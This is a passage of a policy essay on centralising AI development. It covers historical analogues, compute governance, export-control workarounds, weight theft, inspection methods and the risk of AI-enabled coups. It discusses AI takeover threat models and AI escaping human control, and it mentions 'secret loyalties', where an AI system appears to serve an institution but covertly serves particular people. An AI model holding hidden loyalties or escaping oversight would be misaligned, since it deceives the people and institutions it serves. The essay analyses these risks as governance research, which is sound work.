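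### What the scientists kept off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons, although he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for making them (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that some participants saw it as a philosophical question about free inquiry. The Soviet Union had already begun FERMENT, a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA. A statement from the conference is unlikely to have stopped it, but the conference had set aside what may have been the technology's most dangerous use.

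The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out the ethics of altering human beings. When Berg described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, young European researchers argued until midnight about human engineering, though he would have preferred to talk about health hazards. The public also often linked such research to human engineering, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists should not decide alone, but the participants never formally discussed it.

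### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with the university, held public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and created a review board, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

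The city manager explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a board of scientists because they were the ones who disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. Instead, he appointed residents who were not research scientists, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board was not a minipublic, because he picked the members himself rather than drawing lots.

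The board reported in January 1977 that P3 research could go ahead with added safeguards. In February the council passed an ordinance allowing it on those terms, over Vellucci's opposition, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, records that the ordinance banned P4 research, made the NIH guidelines binding and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' committees. The universities' committees had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training, as the National Library of Medicine notes. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board impressed both George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard professors on opposite sides of the dispute.

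The citizens reached nearly the same conclusion about laboratory hazards as the specialists. This suggests that lay people can judge a technical question if they have several months and can consult experts. It doesn't show that they could do so without experts, because the board started from the NIH guidelines and took its extra safeguards from other groups' reports. The board also declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit, so replacing scientists with citizens didn't by itself widen the agenda.

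Some researchers resented the Cambridge rules. Baltimore complained that they prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, did important gene-cloning work at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, so the rules changed where he did the research but did not prevent it.

The council also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and a year later the oversight committee was losing so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. In 1980 Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted a site near Harvard and MIT, revealed the mistake and worked with the city on a new ordinance. Biogen cared more about knowing the rules than about having lenient ones. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but left after residents objected and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, 90 communities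 in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry grow there. The universities were probably a stronger attraction, but regulation didn't drive the companies away.

### A secret programme and an anthrax leak

In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme, which shows that central command can stop a dangerous technology as well as build one. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned such weapons for all its members. The Soviet Union joined but secretly continued its own programme, which employed skilled scientists under military and state control. The treaty gave other countries no right to inspect their work.

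In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the cause was a cloud of spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. The paper documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

The researchers could begin work in the city only in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate relatives. About nine in ten of the patients they could place on a map had been in a narrow strip that ran four kilometres south from the compound. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April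 and very rarely during the rest of the month. Some of the victims were army reservists who had started classes beside the compound that day. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had leaked.

The deception made the response worse. City workers burned uninspected meat, shot stray dogs and washed buildings, and clinics began vaccinating people about two weeks after the leak. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military never told the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and the authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. The false story also worked abroad. When Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, Meselson and three of his later co-authors found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. American intelligence agencies had found signs of an accident,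 such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks, but according to the National Security Archive, they looked carefully for such signs only after reports had reached the West.

Meselson and colleagues did not establish what people at the compound were working on or what had gone wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of the programme's civilian branch, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. A private laboratory could make the same mistake. Because the programme was secret, nobody outside could have inspected the filters beforehand, and the people downwind couldn't find out why they were ill.

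An AI authority created for safety would have different aims from a weapons programme, so the Soviet case counts more against secrecy than against having one authority. The Soviet programme is closer to a national project that keeps its work secret to beat a rival. The case is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that states in a trust dilemma will hold back together, because the Soviet Union went on developing its weapons after the United States gave up its own.

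### Losing a monopoly on secret codes

The National Security Agency dominated cryptography in the United States until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The most advanced methods were classified. Few other organisations had specialists as skilled, so one agency had both the expertise and central command.

In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Both sides know a prime number, p, and a second number, g. One side picks a secret number, a, and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks b and does the same with g^b. Each then raises the number it has received to its own secret power, and both arrive at

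shared key = the remainder when g^(ab) is divided by p

If p is 23, g is 5, a is 6 and b is 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and the shared key is 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but has to work out a or b to get the key. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with ordinary computers when p had hundreds of digits.

The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, regarded such methods as classified, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Hellman had tried to stay out of trouble by asking the NSA which research areas to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have revealed what the agency considered important. An AI authority that kept dangerous findings secret would have the same difficulty telling outside researchers what not to publish.

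The government still controlled exports. According to the National Academies, it treated all cryptographic products as munitions until 1983, and critics said its later exemptions lagged well behind the market. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* dates the start of the open conflict to this proposal. The government had designed part of the chip in secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to evade the feature that let officials listen, and few people bought the chip.

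Companies and privacy groups lobbied Congress to loosen the export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records that the Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and would not require a way for officials to recover the keys. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) says the industry saw the new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, as a victory. The NSA had come to support looser controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Its job was to protect American communications as well as intercept foreign ones, and weak commercial encryption made American communications harder to protect.

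Opponents of central control can fairly call the restrictions on encryption a failure, because the government lost its monopoly and then gave up most of them. Supporters can answer that export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption for more than 20 years, which may have helped intelligence agencies a great deal. Much of what the agencies gained would still be secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the harm to people whose communications were less secure in the meantime.

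### The three cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Soviet biological weapons | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | Laboratories in more than a dozen countries by 1975 | A few states | A few agencies at first; many companies and programmers by the 1990s |
| **Scarce inputs** | Trained staff and secure laboratories; researchers shared the key enzyme freely | Trained staff and equipment for making fine spores; anthrax itself occurs in nature | Mathematical skill, then only a computer |
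| **Detectability** | Experiments were hard to see, but grants, publications and building permits revealed them | Low; independent scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 13 years after the leak | Low; people could copy software privately |
| **Commercial demand** | Little in 1975, strong by the early 1980s | None | Strong by the 1990s |
| **Openness of decisions** | Invited scientists and silent journalists at Asilomar; public hearings in Cambridge | Secret | Secret at first; public lobbying and debate in Congress by the 1990s |

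Commercial demand had opposite effects in the two civilian cases. Software companies fought export controls because the controls drove away foreign customers. Biotechnology companies in Cambridge accepted regulation because it protected them from sudden bans. Companies may resist control less when it clarifies what they are allowed to do than when it shuts them out of a market.

The table can't show which feature mattered most, because the cases differ in all five respects at once, and also in what the people in charge wanted. For example, the good record in Cambridge might be due to openness, or to recombinant DNA being safer than anthrax.

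### How each side chooses its cases

People who trust specialists can cite Asilomar and independent central banks, those who trust citizens can cite Cambridge, and supporters of central command can point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Opponents of central control can cite Sverdlovsk, the Clipper chip and the Soviet attempt to copy Silicon Valley. These examples are real, but they aren't a random sample, because people remember them partly for how clearly they make a point. The three cases in this section aren't a random sample either, since they stand out for how much they differ in who was in control.

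Disasters that never happened are even harder to interpret. No epidemic came from recombinant DNA, which could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* calls the fears of Frankenstein-like microbes greatly overstated. The later history supports this, because the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978, the work expanded enormously and the feared epidemics still didn't come. But that is weaker evidence about the riskiest experiments, which the rules still restricted.

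Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm or by the later benefits, because the participants could not have known about either. That is a fair way to judge whether they decided sensibly. But anyone choosing a system of control for AI also needs to know how such systems turn out, which requires looking at later results.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Vellucci's hearings were public, so anyone can study how the city handled the dispute. The world learned what happened at Sverdlovsk largely because the Soviet Union collapsed. Other secret programmes may have had undiscovered accidents, or may have prevented attacks that nobody can reveal. A count of known failures therefore tends to make open systems look worse than they are.

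A fairer sample would start with a list of technologies chosen before anyone looked at the results. It might include every technology since 1940 that a government or a leading scientific body warned could kill large numbers of people. The list would then include some that turned out harmless and some that never had special controls. For each technology, researchers would record separately how many centres of control there were and whether specialists were in charge. They would also decide in advance how to judge success, taking into account useful work that the controls delayed.

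Even that list would probably be too short for a count of disasters to settle the matter. Suppose that good control cuts each technology's chance of causing a disaster from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 400 technologies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would have to study accidents and near misses instead, which are more common but are also the events that secret programmes are best at hiding. They would also have to avoid counting connected cases as independent. The technique that the scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume using was already part of the Soviet weapons programme, so a success for self-regulation and a failure of central command share some of the same science.

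## Which features of AI make central control easier or harder

We can't tell from history which features of a technology matter most, but some clearly affect whether an authority can enforce its orders. Training a frontier model takes huge data centers full of chips that very few companies can make, but the finished model is a file that fits on a portable disk. An authority therefore has a much better chance of stopping a training run than of getting a model back afterwards.

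### Four properties of compute

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the inputs, and the trained model that results, as follows:

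| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Excludable** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Quantifiable** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Concentrated supply** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but figures from 2026 mostly support the ones for compute.

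A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch's researchers work from satellite images, building permits and the visible cooling equipment, and about 80 per cent of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They can also assess sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) credits a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as a common unit.)

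The method misses much of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracks hold about 44 per cent of the total, and sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 100 MW site could perform roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about six times Epoch's speculative estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. Finding a building also doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers.

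Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed, so a law can set a numerical limit on compute. Talent is much harder to measure, and governments that respect civil liberties can't ration it.

The supply chain is so concentrated that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and its manufacturer can't buy the machines it would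 need to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Controls on AI chips for data centres need not affect ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. But only a few governments can withhold them, and other countries have leverage over other parts of the supply chain. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and China as dominant in critical raw materials.

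These properties help whoever gives the orders, whether a president or a panel of scientists. Expertise matters more for deciding how much compute is dangerous.

### Export controls and ways around them

The United States already uses chips as a point of control by banning sales of its most advanced ones to China. Companies have looked for ways around the ban. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the licence requirement covers any buyer whose ultimate parent company is based in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers. That sum would buy about 60,000 of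 Nvidia's B300 chips at Epoch's rough price of $40,000 each, ignoring the cost of the rest of the servers.

A company can also rent chips abroad without importing any. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule from November that requires overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia to identify their users. According to CBS News's *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

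According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, a data centre needs a licence to serve such companies above a limit of about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. The limit is therefore low enough to slow a serious developer down. A customer could rent from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

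Buyers' own governments may restrict chips too. Nvidia received American licences to sell its H200 chip to China, but by May it hadn't shipped any, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States insisted that Chinese customers use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

### What chip controls leave out

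Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, but running a copy of it doesn't. Huawei's latest chip has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them could hold a model with a trillion weights. They would cost $280,000 at $20,000 each, a price Epoch considers a reasonable guess. Smaller models need much less hardware. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier within a year.

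Governments can treat a model as a controlled export, as a US order did in June 2026, but this works only while the weights remain private. The knowledge needed to train models is even harder to contain, because researchers publish many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change jobs.

Private companies led AI development before governments took much interest. The US government built the first atomic bombs in its own factories, so it never had to take control from anyone, whereas an AI authority would have to take it from private companies. Few companies work at the frontier, so they are easy to find and give orders to. But stopping them would be expensive. Epoch estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

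Because AI has so many uses, restrictions on it are hard to target. The November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but these run on the same kinds of chips as frontier models, so a company could claim the exemption and use some of the chips for something else. Sastry and colleagues also warn that specialised models, for instance for military use, could pose major risks while using too little compute to fall under compute limits.

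Developers can also transfer capability from a strong model to a weaker one through distillation, which means sending the strong model many questions and training the weaker one to reproduce its answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $25,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. The developers still need a reasonably good model to start from, but they avoid some of the expense of working out how to improve it. Any company that sells access to its best model therefore helps its rivals to some extent. It can look for suspicious accounts or make its answers less useful, as Anthropic did for a time, though this may also affect honest customers. A central authority could limit distillation by limiting access, but this would also reduce the benefits of access.

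### How far open models trail

When an authority restricts a capability, it delays other people's access only until somebody publishes a model with that capability. The following table gives estimates of that delay from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

| Published | Measured by | Skill | Open models trail by |
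|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber only | 6–7 months |

The May figure is an average since January and uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI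 warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

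In a later joint test by the two institutes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if closed models refuse most hacking requests, because a model trained on their answers would then learn little about hacking.

Uren (2026) argues in a Lawfare newsletter that progress in open models makes the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. The tests support a weaker claim, that restriction delays the spread of similar capabilities by months rather than years. Those months could serve as Toner's adaptation buffer, but a model that trails the frontier can still do harm. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

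The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so an American authority couldn't stop their publication. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that even the American government's voluntary reviews don't cover open models. An international authority would need China's cooperation. Chip controls haven't stopped China from developing competitive models. Goujon and colleagues rate it as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, despite its weakness in chips. Rented or smuggled chips, distillation and more efficient training may all have contributed. The controls could still have had an effect, because nobody knows how Chinese models would compare without them.

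### How a compute limit wears out

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability takes C FLOP now and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = C/g^t

A limit on compute therefore controls less and less. Cheaper chips also let more people afford the same number of operations. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Epoch estimate that AI chip performance per dollar improves by 37 per cent a year. The cost of reaching a fixed capability then falls by a factor of 1.37 × g each year.

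| g | Compute falls a hundredfold in | Cost falls a hundredfold in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP of rented computing would cost at least $100 million. The hourly price and chip speed they assumed imply about $520 million. If that cost fell a hundredfold, the same capability would cost about $5 million, which many small companies and some criminal gangs could pay.

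The value of g is hard to estimate. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored well above the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with less than a quarter of the training compute, which suggests a g of at least 1.8. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with about an eleventh of the compute. Taken literally, that would make g more than 150, which is not believable. Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and GPT-5 may have used more than it needed. Distillation also distorts such comparisons, because the copy's total leaves out the compute used to train the model it copied. Some newer models also use more compute before answering, so part of the work has moved from training to use.

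An authority can lower its compute limit as efficiency improves. If g is 3 and a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years, close to the illustrative run in the first section. The authority would then have many more developers to supervise. Leading companies would meanwhile have advanced further, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Compute limits are therefore better at controlling who gets a capability first, and how long others wait, than at keeping it scarce indefinitely. This makes them more useful for gaining time to prepare defences than for enforcing a permanent ban.

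### Guarding the weights

A limit on training is of little use if thieves can copy the model. RAND's five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. The routine operations of the most capable intelligence agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations.

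Each level also protects against the attackers covered by the levels below it. An authority that wants to keep a model from China or Russia for years needs the fifth level, because a decisive model would be a top priority for any intelligence agency.

A single project looks easier to guard than several. If five companies hold similar models, a thief will target the one with the worst security, so money spent protecting the other four does little good. A single project could spend the whole security budget on one site and let fewer people near the weights. But every spy would concentrate on it, and one disloyal employee, like Klaus Fuchs in the Manhattan Project, might leak secrets that five rival companies would have kept from one another.

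For security, the number of copies of a model probably matters as much as the number of organisations that hold it. A one-gigabit-per-second line could carry a trillion weights (two terabytes) out of a building in about four and a half hours. Capping outgoing traffic at one megabit per second would stretch the same theft to about six months. A research site could work under that cap, but a company with millions of customers has to send out far more data and run copies in several places. A government project that sold access to the public would have the same problem. Much of the security advantage of central control would therefore come from not having customers, and a private laboratory could get the same benefit by using its most dangerous model only for research.

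### Compute and uranium

People who want an AI counterpart to the IAEA often compare compute with uranium. Sastry and colleagues also make this comparison but call it imperfect. In their version, an AI chip is like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

| Feature | Uranium | Compute and models | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers** | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of dual-use equipment under international control | One company at some steps | Compute |
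| **Detection** | Large plants; radiation that instruments can pick up at borders | Large data centres; chips give off no telltale radiation | Data centres are easy to find, but loose chips are not |
| **Measure of danger** | Enrichment level, which narrows the likely uses | Training compute, which is only a rough guide to capability | Uranium |
| **Amount needed** | Physics sets a minimum for each bomb | Falls every year | Uranium |
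| **Copying** | Every bomb needs new material | One trained model yields any number of copies | Uranium |
| **Leaked designs** | Rarely enough to build a bomb | Leaked weights are the finished product | Uranium |
| **Civilian demand** | Mainly power stations, medicine and research | Most industries | Uranium |

The comparison with nuclear controls works well for stopping the first dangerous training run but poorly after that. Nuclear inspectors use breakout time, the shortest time in which a country could make enough enriched uranium for one weapon. At 40 per cent of full speed, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would need about a year to perform 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Forethought's proposed project would require approval. Colossus 2, with about 14 times the computing power, would need less than a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, each site could get the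 same result in a third of the time with the same chips. Inspectors can calculate breakout time for uranium from a country's centrifuges and stock of material, but for AI they would also have to know its best algorithms.

Supporters of comparing AI to nuclear weapons can point out that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon, partly because nuclear materials are controlled. But those controls took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall almost 60,000-fold in one decade.

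### What inspectors can check

Outsiders can already find most of the very largest data centres and estimate their power. With access to a site, inspectors could also count the chips and check serial numbers against the manufacturers' sales records. They would have to be extremely thorough, because a hidden site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need only about 0.4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia is producing in 2026.

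Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought monitoring workloads with the techniques of the time would probably be too intrusive for an international agreement. Even a count of the chips might reveal secrets. Nuclear inspectors have a partial solution in "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. An equivalent for AI might show an inspector only whether a computation complied with the rules.

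The chips themselves could provide some of this evidence. A chip might regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. Inspectors would later repeat a few randomly chosen stages of the training and see whether each led from one fingerprint to the next. If a developer had falsified a fraction f of the stages and inspectors checked k of them, then

chance of catching the developer = 1 − (1 − f)^k

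If a developer falsified 5 per cent of the stages, 60 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. But the developer keeps the chips in its own building, so it could spend months trying to tamper with them. It could also train a forbidden model on other chips the inspectors didn't know about.

Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that could not be joined into very large clusters, or that would start a large training run only after several parties approved it. They present these ideas as sketches that need more research. The American rule of November 2026 relies on licences, customer checks and reports from data centres, which all depend on people telling the truth. An agreement made now would probably have to start with methods like these and with satellite images. These would make a gigantic project hard to hide for long, but would give much less warning of one a tenth the size.

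## Whether central control creates a greater danger than it removes

Satellites and inspectors can help a government find other people's data centres, but if the government runs the largest one itself, somebody else has to be able to restrain the government. Opponents of a single project fear that nobody could, because the people in charge would control the most capable AI systems and no rival would have anything similar.

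### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones. They call the paper a rough research note. They think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. They are fairly confident only that centralisation would make Western developers race one another less and would concentrate power more.

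Merging companies into a single project might reduce racing only a little. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. A merger would also remove the benefits of competition, which gives companies reasons to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research, if only to look responsible.

The effect of central control on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's chips should speed up the project, and a bigger lead would let the project slow down later for safety. But one large organisation might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause, however large the lead.

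Centralisation could shrink the American lead if China also speeds up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States is 36 months from superhuman AI and China is 48 months away, a lead of 12 months. If centralisation cuts the American time by a quarter and China does nothing, the lead grows to 21 months. If China also cuts its time by a quarter, the lead falls to 9 months. A Chinese cut of only about 19 per cent would bring the lead back to 12 months.

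Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract earlier and more serious attacks. They therefore think it would protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which is highly skilled and would have the strongest motive. A very large project might be harder to protect than several smaller ones, because it could have more staff and buildings than all of them combined.

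A single project would concentrate power further, partly because it would have no Western rivals to expose its misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government too, since a president can give more attention to one project than to each of five. The size of the increase depends on how concentrated power would become with several projects, and on how well the government designed the single one.

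Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the benefits of centralisation probably don't justify this danger. They expect China to respond, and they think the US government could regulate and protect several companies. They therefore rely on the government to regulate companies well, while doubting that anyone could restrain a project run by the government itself. These judgements are compatible, because regulating others is easier than regulating oneself, but a government that would run a project badly might also regulate companies badly. They accept that if one arrangement would be done well, the other probably would be too, and they think how well an arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects.

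Their conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, and they put the risk of catastrophe from this below 10 per cent. Paul Christiano helped to invent a training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI centre. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

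Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of a takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the project removes 2 points of risk and adds 5, but if it starts at 50 per cent, the project removes 10 and still adds only 5. A high estimate of takeover risk doesn't by itself favour a single project, because a fiercer race with China could lead the project to raise that risk instead. Christiano's proposals include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

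### Why rulers need other people

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to sign orders. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, they failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint by letting a small group use AI systems to do work that once required many people's cooperation. If the group also had exclusive access to the best systems, nobody else would have comparable means to resist it.

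A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that a plan to seize power needs the help of N people, and that each would refuse or report it with probability p, whatever the others did. Then

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, a plan that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of meeting no refusal, while a plan that needs 5 people has a 77 per cent chance. The same formula produces the unilateralist's curse, but here society is safer when any one person can act alone by refusing. In practice people watch one another, so one refusal might lead to many others, or fear might keep anyone from refusing.

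The argument depends on AI systems obeying orders that people might refuse. Developers could train a system to reject unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the training could remove that safeguard. Hadshar and Davidson also worry about "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve an institution but really serves particular people. These would be easier to hide if no competing project had experts who could find them.

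AI companies' own staff currently provide some restraint. A Brookings article points out that building anything new takes many people, so a few committed employees can influence what a company makes. But perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and the company's leaders control the money. Some researchers have resigned after finding they couldn't change their company's direction, and others with similar ideas will take their place.

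Staff will have less influence as AI does more of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They warn that people who drop out of the work may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. They are mainly concerned that AI will escape control. But the people who drop out might also have noticed their employer misusing AI, and a fully automated laboratory would have few staff left to object.

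Chan and colleagues also say that automating important government functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. Davidson is one of the paper's 22 authors, so this isn't independent support for the coup argument. The paper also gives reasons for doubt. AI could surpass people at narrow tasks such as mathematics long before it can do everything, and the spread of AI to other organisations could help preserve existing checks on power. Software will probably also replace analysts and programmers sooner than it replaces soldiers.

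The head of a private laboratory could also replace dissenters with AI. Centralisation makes this danger worse because it removes competitors who might notice and resist with their own AI systems.

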